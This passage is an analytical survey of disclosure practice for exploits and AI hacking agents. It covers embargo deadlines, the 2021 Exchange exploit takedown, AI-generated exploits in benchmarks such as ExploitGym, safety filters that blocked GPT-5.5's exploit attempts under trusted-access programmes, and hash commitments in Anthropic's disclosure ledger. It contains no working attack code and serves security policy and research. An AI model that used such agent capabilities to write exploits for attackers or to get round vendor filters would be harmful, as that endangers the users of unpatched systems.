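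## Publication rules for exploits of known vulnerabilities

The Illinois researchers defended their secrecy as best practice, while Rohlf thought it pointless because the flaws were already public. Both positions have some support in the customs that security researchers developed, long before AI agents, for deciding when to publish a flaw and when to publish code that exploits it. But these customs usually set a date for publication, and the Illinois researchers set no date for releasing their prompts and agent code.

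### From private report to public exploit

Coordinated disclosure typically goes through six steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, usually with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. They agree on a deadline, or the finder sets one, after which she may publish even without a fix.
3. The maintainer writes a fix and releases it.
4. Both sides check a draft of the advisory and publish it, and a CVE record follows.
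5. The finder publishes the technical details, such as where the flaw sits and how to trigger it.
6. Somebody publishes exploit code, or nobody does.

People agree more about the steps leading up to an advisory than about publishing technical details and exploit code. CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, advises participants to decide case by case whether to include a proof of concept or give only a brief description and a remedy. They have to publish enough to make system owners act, because owners often put off patching until they know a vulnerability exists. CERT/CC also says that coordinated disclosure typically leaves out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow attackers down.

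CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a publication deadline of 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changes to a core part of an operating system. Vendors can also negotiate another date.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch becomes available to users. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90.

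A researcher reported the flaw in Tidebook, the imaginary harbour program, on 5 March. Under its default policy, CERT/CC would have disclosed it on 19 April, two days before the maintainers put the fix in their repository. Project Zero would have given them until 3 June to release a fix and, because they released version 4.2 on 12 May, would have published the details on 11 June. By then, strangers had already published a proof of concept and a complete exploit.

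| | Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 45 days |
| Patch released in time | Details 30 days after the patch | Disclosure on day 45 or another agreed date |
| Patch slightly late | Up to 14 days' grace on request, with details on day 120 | Open to negotiation |
| No patch | Details on day 90 | Disclosure on day 45 |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days to patch, with up to 3 days' grace | Earlier disclosure possible, no fixed period |
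| Exploit code | Details have often included a proof of concept | Refused to distribute exploits in 2000; no rule in the current policy |

Willis (2021), who leads Project Zero, announced the 30 days for installing patches as a trial. According to The Record (2021), a security news site, vendors had complained that users had no time to update before the details appeared. Those details had often included a weakened proof of concept.

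Project Zero had earlier defended publication on much the same grounds as Rohlf. TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* reports the team's view that turning one of its published flaws into a reliable exploit took considerable skill and resources, and that an attacker with both could have built an exploit without its help. That argument was reasonable in 2019, but it depends on exploits being difficult to write, and AI models have since made writing them easier.

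When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day disclosure deadline, it was asked whether it was moving to full disclosure and replied, "We will not distribute exploits" (CERT/CC, 2000). In its experience, exploits helped few people compared with the number harmed by malicious users who had them. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, whose vulnerability alerts often included exploits, told Government Technology that many vendors would call a problem theoretical until somebody wrote an exploit for it. Neither CERT/CC nor Levy offered figures. CERT/CC's current policy no longer contains the refusal, but its definition of coordinated disclosure still favours withholding the proof of concept.

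Since July 2025, Project Zero has also publicly announced each flaw report within about a week of filing it (Willis, 2025). The aim is to alert companies that build the faulty component into their own products and have to pass the fix on to users. As The Record reports, the notice names the vendor, the product and the dates but leaves out technical details, proofs of concept and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw.

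On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's tracker, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), listed 57 flaws reported that year that vendors had dealt with, all but three of them within 90 days. Another six had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. For 46 of the 57, the team did not know when the fix had first protected a user's device. A 30-day wait after a patch is therefore only a rough allowance for the time users need to install it.

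### When exploit code may follow a CVE

The CVE process does not set a date for publishing exploit code. In CERT/CC's sequence for vendors, the participants share a draft, publish, and submit the CVE record, and then the National Vulnerability Database adds an entry. A researcher may publish an exploit before these steps, on the same day, months later or never, and the CVE record will look the same.

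Under Project Zero's timetable, there was little reason to hold back the agent's exploits for much longer once the paper appeared in April 2024, at least for flaws with a patch. The most recent of the Illinois group's 15 flaws became public on 18 March. If vendors had a patch ready by the day each flaw became public, the 30 days had passed for all of them by 17 April.

Project Zero's 90-day timetable can apply to the prompt and agent code only if OpenAI counts as the vendor, because patching any other program would not make a general agent harmless. If OpenAI received the report by the time the April paper came out, the 90 days would have ended before the end of July 2024. Customary security practice therefore supports a delay much better than it supports keeping the prompt private indefinitely.

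### The Exchange exploit on GitHub

A dispute in 2021 was about whether a researcher should publish exploit code for a flaw that already had a patch. On 2 March, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four zero-day vulnerabilities in Exchange, its email server software. Hackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to press reports that Vice cites. The following week, the security researcher Nguyen Jang published a proof of concept on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. It combined two of the flaws, and GitHub removed it within hours.

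GitHub told Vice that it had removed the code because attackers were actively exploiting the recently disclosed vulnerability it targeted. Jang accepted the removal, saying that the code did not work without changes and that he had wanted to warn people to patch their servers while they still could. Three researchers confirmed to The Record that the code worked after some adjustments, so an attacker with a little skill could probably have used it.

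CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes a disagreement over publishing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that a public proof of concept can give organisations the incentive they need to patch. Other analysts replied that small organisations may lack the staff to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of Red Canary, another security company, thought researchers could study an exploit privately and publish only advice on defending against it.

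In Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins responds to the argument that Microsoft had already fixed the flaws. He points out that more than 50,000 Exchange servers still lacked the patch and calls releasing a complete exploit reckless. But attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers without Jang's code, so GitHub's removal of it could at most have kept it from additional attackers.

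DEVCORE, the security company that had reported the flaws to Microsoft, published its technical details on 6 August, 156 days after the date it gives for the patch. Jang had waited about a week. Both were dealing with the same public flaws and unpatched servers, and neither could have determined the right publication date from the CVE records.

GitHub rewrote its rules in June 2021. The Hacker News (2021) describes the revision as a direct result of criticism of the Exchange removal. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits "dual-use" material, which can serve both attack and defence, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm.

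GitHub's current rules, *Active Malware or Exploits*, allow it to restrict research code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, where attackers use GitHub itself to deliver an exploit. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and it removes the code only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the code's owner can appeal. GitHub said it removed Jang's code because attackers were exploiting the flaw, but that reason alone would probably not be enough today. The rules would also generally allow a research group to post a hacking agent.

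### China's rules of 2021

China regulates vulnerability disclosure by law. The lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) report that three government bodies issued new provisions on vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021, effective 1 September. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, the provisions restrict researchers from publishing details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to release a fix. They also set a two-day deadline for passing details of a reported flaw to the state, which applies to vendors, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*.

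The Record summarises Article 4 as a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about vulnerabilities. The Hacker News quotes its text, which bans these activities only when they are done "illegally". Article 4 alone therefore does not outlaw all vulnerability research, and its effect depends on what other provisions make illegal.

The law firm Garrigues describes stricter duties for cybersecurity platforms under Chinese rules. Platforms generally may not publish a vulnerability before there is a way to fix it, and they may not publish its details. During important events, they need government approval to publish at all. An exploit reveals how a flaw works, so posting one would presumably count as publishing details. Under Project Zero's policy, a patch starts a countdown to publishing the details, but Garrigues mentions no date after which platforms may publish them.

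### What attack data can and cannot show

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra presented in 2011, came closest to measuring the effect of disclosure. It used security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company to compare immediately disclosed flaws with others. Attacks on the immediately disclosed flaws began sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but their total volume was slightly lower. The study was observational, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. It also measured the effect of disclosing a flaw early, not of publishing code after a patch.

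In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), Allen Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for only about 4 per cent of CVEs within a year. Their result depends on the exploit collections they searched, and it does not show whether anyone used the code. The Illinois flaws were unusual by that measure, since Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15.

Counting public exploits has since become harder. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025. Much of the growth in the number of exploits came from AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which did not work or were misleading. A researcher who finds a public exploit therefore has to run it before concluding that it helped attackers.

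VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed the 495 flaws added to it in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication of the CVE to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. But the number exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, close to the 194 for 2025 and the 196 for 2024. The number of new CVEs rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, and the number of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent.

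The median can fall even if attackers don't exploit any flaw sooner. Suppose they exploit five flaws 0, 30, 120, 400 and 900 days after publication, for a median of 120 days. If a rise in new CVEs then leads them to exploit two more, after 20 and 60 days, the median falls to 60 days. Some of the fall in VulnCheck's figure may come from a larger number of recent flaws.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains open-source software, cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, compared with about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The negative figure means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch. This is compatible with VulnCheck's figure of 80 days, which is a median measured from the CVE, whereas the negative figure is a mean measured from the patch. A few flaws that attackers used long before anyone fixed them can pull a mean below zero.

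Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the 1.4 per cent ratio of exploited flaws to new CVEs overall. This is evidence against the idea that AI finds especially dangerous flaws. It is little evidence of how attackers will use AI, because the figure is based on who found the flaw, not who wrote the exploit. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a CVE is published, so the count will probably rise.

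None of this shows that publishing exploit code causes attacks. VulnCheck measured time from the CVE's publication, not from the release of code. It found evidence that 23.43 per cent of the 495 flaws were exploited on or before the day their CVEs were published. Code that researchers released later cannot have caused those first attacks, though it may have led to more.

Even a study that recorded the date of every exploit would have to account for researchers and criminals often being interested in the same flaws. A serious vulnerability in a popular product attracts both groups, so public exploits and attacks would occur together even if neither influenced the other. Attacks can also prompt researchers to publish code, as happened with Exchange. Once an exploit is public, defenders can use it to write detection rules and may notice attacks they would otherwise have missed.

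Some attackers work without public exploit code. In January 2026, VulnCheck found no public or commercial exploit for roughly a third of the 2025 flaws that criminals had used in ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. A better test of publication's effect on attacks would compare similar flaws whose exploits came out at different times for reasons unrelated to attackers' interest, such as a change in a disclosure policy. It would also need to record how many systems were still unpatched when each exploit came out.

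### Embargoes under strain

In August 2026, Madhavapeddy received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web programs in the OCaml programming language. The flaw could let a visitor reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve. He asked an AI agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro to look for this general kind of flaw, and it found several related ones. The agent also produced an exploit in less than a minute and tried it on a local server.

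Madhavapeddy then opened a public proposal to fix the flaw, so that more people could review it. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated programs were watching public repositories for security fixes.

The timing fits his explanation, but automated scanners have long sent such requests to websites everywhere. Linking these requests to the proposal with confidence would require comparing the logs with those from earlier days. Madhavapeddy himself ended the secrecy by posting the fix, so the case also does not show that attackers broke an embargo. Tidebook's maintainers likewise ended the secrecy when they put corrected code into their repository three weeks before the advisory. In August 2026, however, three weeks would have been a very long time for a flaw to remain visible through a published fix.

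He claims more broadly that a rumour of a flaw is now enough to find it. He cites the Illinois agent, which did much better with CVE descriptions than without them. But a CVE description is more than a rumour, and the Illinois result does not show how little information would be enough. His own experiment is better evidence, although he knew which part of the code to examine. He also mentions a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, that someone first tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory, when no public proof of concept existed.

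According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors on a five-day embargo for a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, so that they could prepare their patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

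Everyone who had agreed to the embargo may have kept it. About a week earlier, another team had published a different Linux flaw, Copy Fail, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. That publication may have led several people to search for similar mistakes. An embargo binds only those who have agreed to it, so it protects users only until someone else finds the flaw.

In the third case, a pseudonymous researcher published without seeking an embargo. On 27 June 2026, the researcher began publishing Exploitarium, a collection on GitHub that grew to more than 30 proofs of concept for flaws in open-source software. The researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that none of the maintainers had received notice. An OpenAI model had helped find the flaws, but the researcher claimed to have written the proofs of concept by hand.

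The researcher argued that newcomers learn more from current flaws than from old ones, and that publication makes maintainers fix problems sooner. The affected projects included the Linux kernel, the VLC media player and libssh2, a library that other programs use for secure connections. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, considered the libssh2 flaw the most serious in the collection and said attackers were exploiting it. He also said the community had dismissed some of the other flaws as unimportant.

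The attacks on libssh2 may not have started from Exploitarium. VulnCheck had disclosed the same flaw through formal channels and credited a different researcher, so an attacker could have used either source. Maintainers had added a fix to the development version but had not yet finished an official release, so many users had nothing to install. Andrews also wrote 44 detection rules and published them as the collection grew, so some defenders benefited from the collection.

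### Shorter deadlines and fewer details

According to The Decoder, security analyst Himanshu Anand thinks researchers should press vendors for embargoes much shorter than 90 days. When he reported a flaw in an online shop, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If that many honest people had found it, others had probably found it and said nothing. During a long embargo, people who already know about a flaw can exploit it, while users cannot take precautions.

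*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026), from an April 2026 discussion on the oss-security mailing list, recommends treating any vulnerability found with a language model as already publicly known. Lang, who works at the software company Red Hat, reasoned that the same model would give a similar answer to anyone who asked a similar question. In May, Coopersmith (2026) added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several internet name servers seemed to share Lang's doubts about embargoes.

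Lang's rule is prudent for maintainers, but it overstates how predictable the models are. A flaw that an agent finds in one run in fifty is not public in the way a CVE is, and other people may not think to ask about that part of the program. Duplicate reports are better evidence, because they show that separate people found the same flaw.

Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, wrote in the same discussion that the flood of reports was straining the projects' private procedures, which allow embargoes of up to 90 days. Shorter embargoes would let more people help by moving the work into public sooner, but they would not give volunteers more time to write a fix. If an embargo ends before the fix is ready, users learn of a flaw they cannot patch.

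The argument for withholding technical details is that organisations install patches slowly. Tenable's (2026) overview of Verizon's annual data breach report gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32. If users of the products Project Zero examines were equally slow, more than half of the patches would still be missing when the details came out after 30 days. Consumer devices that update automatically should be patched faster.

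Network equipment maker Cisco will no longer publish separate advisories for some lower-risk flaws that it finds itself, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco refines its risk-based vulnerability disclosure for the AI era*. Customers will instead receive general information about a release that contains security fixes, and further details may follow. Cisco will still publish detailed advisories for critical flaws, flaws under attack and flaws that attackers seem more likely to exploit.

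A silent fix, one whose release notes do not mention a vulnerability, denies attackers a convenient description of the flaw, but CERT/CC warns that users are far less likely to install it than a fix the vendor clearly describes. Attackers may not need the description. Anand used a language model to build an exploit from a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, in 30 minutes, and Anthropic's N-day study found that its best model could do similar work on Firefox in under an hour.

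A shorter embargo and a delay before publishing exploit code can work together. A maintainer could release the fix and a clear advisory as soon as both are ready, while the finder keeps her exploit private for another month. Users would know what to install, and attackers would have to write their own exploit or find one elsewhere. If current models can exploit the flaw from the patch, withholding the code may delay a capable attacker by less than a day. The extra month would mostly protect against people who lack access to such a model or can't get it to write the exploit.

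## Ways to release part of the work

Researchers have several options between full release and silence. They can wait a month before publishing an exploit, send the material to people who ask for it, publish a test without its answers, or publish a fingerprint of a document they will reveal later.

### Access on request

In the simplest arrangement, the authors publish their paper and send the withheld prompts and code to people who ask, as the Illinois group offered to do with its prompt in April 2024. The authors decide who qualifies, which gives them a conflict of interest, because the people with the best reason to ask are often those who doubt the result. If the authors refuse a critic on security grounds, readers of the paper won't know. The authors could reduce this problem by stating their conditions in the paper, having someone outside the group settle disputed requests, and reporting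 how many requests they refused.

An identity check doesn't show how carefully a recipient will look after a file. Suppose that each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the prompt, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, with ten recipients, and 64 per cent with 50. The 2 per cent is invented, but any such risk grows with each recipient, and the authors can't recall a leaked prompt. They could trace a leak by giving each recipient slightly different wording, but then the recipients wouldn't be repeating quite the same experiment. Putting different comments in each copy of the agent code would avoid that problem.

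Companies that sell access to AI models can switch off some safeguards for approved security researchers without sending anyone a file. *ExploitGym* used two programs that do this, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's default filters, when turned back on, blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit using the paper's standard prompt, 88.2 per cent of them before the agent had used a tool. The paper did not test prompts designed to get around the filters, so a determined attacker might do better. The filters would also stop an honest researcher without approval from repeating the experiment.

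A research group could copy this arrangement by keeping its agent private and running it for other people. A critic would choose a known flaw, and the group would run the agent on it and return the log with the prompt removed. This would take the group more time than sending a file, and the critic would have to trust the group to run the agent it had described.

Access is of little use to other readers if the recipients can't discuss what they find. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Tech Brew, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the participants included around 50 technology and finance companies and the Pentagon, and that Anthropic later loosened their confidentiality terms so that they could share findings with other companies and the public. According to Anthropic, its partners had asked for the confidentiality. Conditions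 on access can therefore protect the recipients' interests as well as public safety. Authors who impose conditions should publish them, including how they check applicants. Anyday Security did not explain its checks for ExploitTotal.

### Delayed release

A delay needs an event that ends it, which for an exploit is usually a patch or a deadline. *ExploitGym* says that if its tests reveal an unknown flaw, the related material will be withheld until there is a patch or 90 days have passed.

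Anthropic's researchers were more cautious with the two detailed exploits in Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They chose Linux flaws that had been patched for more than a year and exploits that need a setting most well-protected machines disable, and they judged that publishing these added no risk. This kind of delay suits a demonstration, since an old flaw can show a model's abilities as well as a new one. But the model is also more likely to have seen a solution to an old flaw in its training data, and in a few cases Mythos Preview did refer to published exploits.

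When a policy contains several deadlines, outsiders may not know which one applies. In June 2026, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's disclosure policy was contradictory. The company aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but it also generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two rules are compatible if "details" means a warning and "full technical details" means an explanation of how to trigger the flaw, though the policy could have made this clearer.

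Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company will aim to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or once there is a patch, if that is sooner. Full technical details will generally follow 30 days after the patch. If Anthropic had reported the flaw in Tidebook, the imaginary harbour program, on 5 March and rated it high, the 30 days would have ended on 4 April. The maintainers released their fix on 12 May, so even with the 14-day extension the policy allows, harbours would have learned of the flaw more than three weeks before they could install it.

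Since no patch makes a general hacking agent harmless, its authors need another event to determine when they release the withheld prompts and code. They could wait until the company withdraws the model the agent was built for, but by then nobody could repeat the experiment. Waiting until a freely available agent does equally well on the same tests would fit the reason for secrecy best, but somebody would have to keep running the comparison. A fixed date is cruder but much easier to enforce, because any reader can see when it has passed. The authors could still extend it if they explained why.

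### Benchmarks without solutions

Researchers can also release a test without the exploits that solve it. The test includes vulnerable programs in isolated environments and a grader that checks whether an attack has worked. Other groups can then run their own agents on it and compare the results.

CVE-Bench, from Kang's laboratory, lets other groups test their own agents on 40 critical flaws. The grader checks whether the agent has achieved one of eight results, such as logging in as an administrator without permission. A group that runs CVE-Bench learns how well its own agent performs, but not how the Illinois agent got its results.

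*ExploitGym* is much larger, with 898 tasks. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it, but it doesn't receive the patch by default. It has to turn the proof of concept into an exploit that retrieves a random secret from a protected file.

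Mythos Preview produced its 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 its 120 with two hours per task under the trusted-access programmes. These tests left out common protections, such as placing a program at unpredictable addresses in memory. When the researchers added the protections and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

The researchers can't publish a complete set of answers because they don't have a working exploit for every task. All their runs together solved 239 tasks, and some of the other 659 may be impossible. This makes the failures hard to interpret, but it also means that models can't have memorised a full set of solutions.

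Google's kernelCTF collection already contained exploits and detailed explanations for some kernel flaws. The researchers reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw and removed the exploitation details from the description. The tasks therefore leave out the full exploits and explanations, which are still available online.

A benchmark can give attackers something new even if it is released without exploits. *ExploitGym* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs for flaws that had none. For part of the V8 set, Google keeps the original inputs private, so the researchers recovered substitutes from the tests that developers added with each patch. Every flaw was patched before it entered the collection, but some machines won't have the patch. Anyone who receives these tasks gets a proof of concept for each flaw, and the benchmark measures how often a model can turn one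 into an exploit.

The agent code is less of an obstacle to repeating these experiments than it was with the Illinois papers, because the researchers used the AI companies' own programming agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. However, Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions that the other models did not. Checking the figure of 157 would require both that file and access to the model. The file's contents may also account for part of the difference between the two leading models.

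The judging also needs checking, because AI judges decided whether each successful run had used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but was judged to have used the intended flaw in only 157. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. When the researchers compared the judges with human reviewers on 58 runs, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time, while one based on Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two runs. Only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high.

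The paper includes a shortened log of one successful attack, in which GPT-5.4 exploited V8 in 71 minutes for $15.80. The attack failed once the researchers turned the normal protections back on. Other authors could also publish a log from a deliberately weakened system, so readers can follow the agent's work without receiving an attack that works on an ordinary computer.

### How a hash commitment works

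A hash commitment lets a researcher prove later that she had a document by a certain date. She runs the document through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint.

A toy version can be worked out by hand. Suppose that the secret document is the single word BERTH. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply each by its position in the word, add the results and keep the last two digits:

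2 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 18 × 3 + 20 × 4 + 8 × 5 = 186, so the hash is 86.

The researcher publishes 86 in March. When she reveals the word in June, anybody can repeat the calculation. If she had changed the word to BIRTH, they would get 94 instead of 86 and know that she had changed it.

This toy function is too weak, because DATE also gives 86 and she could claim she had meant DATE all along. The real function SHA3-224 has 2²²⁴ possible results, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same result, or to work backwards from a result to the document. People can still guess a very short secret by hashing every word in a dictionary until one matches, so a careful researcher commits to a long document or adds a random string to a short one.

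In April 2024, the Illinois group could have published separate hashes of its prompt, agent code and logs. Anyone who later received the prompt on request could have confirmed that it was the version used in the experiment, not an improved one. Someone would still have had to read the logs to find out whether GPT-4 copied public exploits.

### Anthropic's 15 hashes

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues could describe few of the flaws the model had found, because more than 99 per cent were still unpatched. Instead, they published SHA-3-224 hashes of seven reports and eight exploits or proofs of concept. The affected software included web browsers, operating systems and cryptography libraries.

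Another team openly described what the Illinois group had kept private. Its agent was Claude Code in a container without internet access, and its prompt was a paragraph that amounted to plainly asking the model to find a vulnerability. The team also explained that it divided the work by having the model rank a project's files and start with the most promising. It withheld the unpatched flaws, and Anthropic restricted the model.

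Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. If they had reported all the flaws by the day of the announcement, the last deadline would have been 20 August. But they may have reported some later, and outsiders can't calculate the deadlines without the reporting dates.

On 17 July, the post still showed all 15 hashes and no documents. Anthropic hadn't necessarily broken its promise, because it was not yet 20 August. But one of the reports was about a flaw in a cryptography library that became public on the day of the announcement. Under the company's usual 45-day wait after a patch, that report was due around 22 May, so it was apparently late, though not necessarily under the longer limit in the post.

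### The public ledger

In May, Anthropic opened a dashboard with a much longer list of commitments, called a ledger. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to the oss-security mailing list, copied the dashboard's first figures, including 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had patched 629 (about 12 per cent), and the ledger had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026).

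An entry in Anthropic's ledger begins as a hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the entry also shows its status, severity and date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. A reader can then download the original document and compare its SHA-3-512 hash with the one in the ledger, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The document describes the flaw and gives the steps to reproduce it, but includes only a hash of the proof-of-concept code. Anthropic can therefore publish the document, keep the code private and still prove later which code it had.

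When Garrity looked at the ledger about three weeks after it opened, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed, and another 168 were due within a month. The ledger was also missing the only CVE from the April announcement, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. By November the ledger included that CVE and 94 other CVE records. Anthropic counted 230 CVE records for its findings in all, and the rest were still within their disclosure period or awaiting publication by the organisation that had assigned them.

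It is harder to say how many documents were late in November. All 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May would have passed 90 days by 20 August, unless Anthropic granted extensions or withdrew the reports. The dashboard's main figures do not include the number revealed or the number overdue. For a finding that is still secret, the ledger gives the discovery date but not the report date, which is when the 90 days begin. Publishing the report date would let anyone check the deadlines and reveal almost nothing to attackers.

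### What a hash leaves open

A hash proves that somebody had a particular document by the time the hash became public, but not that the document is any good. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Even after Anthropic reveals an exploit, somebody has to run it to find out whether it works.

The date is only as reliable as the person who records it. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says this date can be earlier than the day the hash was calculated or first listed. A sceptic should therefore rely on the date of an independent copy of the hash, such as one in a message to a public mailing list.

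An early date also doesn't prove that Anthropic found a flaw first. VulnCheck counted 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because the maintainers or other researchers had found the flaws independently.

A hash of an exploit also can't show that a model wrote it alone. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities without help after the first prompt, but a finished exploit looks the same whether or not a person corrected the model halfway through. The complete run log would be much better evidence, but the ledger's documents include neither the log nor a hash of it. Adding the hash would take very little effort and would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had edited the log since.

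Somebody could also publish thousands of hashes and reveal only the documents that turned out well. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash and by marking entries it has withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can count the withdrawals but can't examine the mistakes.

Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and warns that these may include false alarms. The 629 patches are better evidence of real flaws, because in each case a maintainer thought the problem worth fixing.

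### Deliberate full release

Some competition organisers ask teams to publish everything. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The seven finalists were to release their systems as open source. Four were available when DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, and the other three were to follow. Anybody could run and adapt a released system, and inspect its prompts, without asking the developers.

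The competition rewarded teams for triggering and repairing flaws, not for taking control of a machine. In 2025, an attacker who used one of these systems to find a flaw would still have had to write the exploit. That was a good reason to consider the release safer than publishing an exploit-writing agent, but it is weaker now because the agents in *ExploitGym* start from the same kind of triggering input, and the best of them turned well over a hundred such inputs into working exploits.

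The reported misuse of HexStrike-AI, another openly released tool, is only weak evidence of successful attacks. But some cases probably remain unknown, because criminals have no reason to say which program they used and victims usually see only the attack. If misuse does become clear, the developers can take down their own copy but not the copies others have downloaded.

The table compares the arrangements for a research group that has a hacking agent and a set of successful attacks.

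| Arrangement | Protection against misuse | What outsiders can check | Cost and likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on request | Good with a few recipients, worse with each one added | Approved recipients can check everything they receive; other readers must trust them | Time spent on requests; leaks, and refusals that nobody hears about |
| Running the agent for others | Good while the authors keep the files | Whether the agent works on flaws that a critic has chosen | Computing and staff time; critics must trust the authors to run the right agent |
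| Delayed release | Good until the chosen date, then none | Nothing at first, everything later | Slower science; the model may be gone by then, or the authors may keep extending the delay |
| Benchmark without solutions | Moderate, because tasks may contain new proofs of concept | How other agents perform, but not the original attacks | A lot of work to build and maintain; flawed graders, and exploits already on the web |
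| Hash commitment | Very good while the document stays secret | That the document existed by a certain date, once the authors reveal it | Almost nothing to publish; the authors may reveal it late, selectively or never |
| Full release | None after publication | Nearly everything, if the release includes the logs | Little work for the authors; they cannot take the material back |

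## What authors do and what conferences require

In April 2024, the Illinois researchers defended withholding their prompt as best practice. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, who build hacking agents at TU Wien in Vienna, have since examined whether other authors release their prompts and code. The first version of their survey, *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2025), covered 15 systems described in 16 papers. Ten papers came with full code, and three more included example prompts. For the remaining three, all from the Illinois group, neither was public.

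### An audit of 54 papers

In 2026, Happe and Cito revised the survey and extended it to 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents. They found 35 of them through Scopus, a database of academic publications. The other 19 were preprints that cited at least one of two early papers on the subject. They excluded benchmarks, as well as systems that only generate exploits.

The researchers coded each paper on 11 points, such as whether its authors recognise the risk of misuse, release their code and advise defenders. One researcher did the main coding. As a check, two AI models coded the papers from the same instructions, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

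| What the authors made public | Papers | Share | Group in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 21 | 39% | Released |
| Offensive prompts, but not the full code | 6 | 11% | Released |
| Nothing, or access under conditions, for stated security reasons | 4 | 7% | Withheld |
| Nothing, with no security reason given | 23 | 43% | Withheld |

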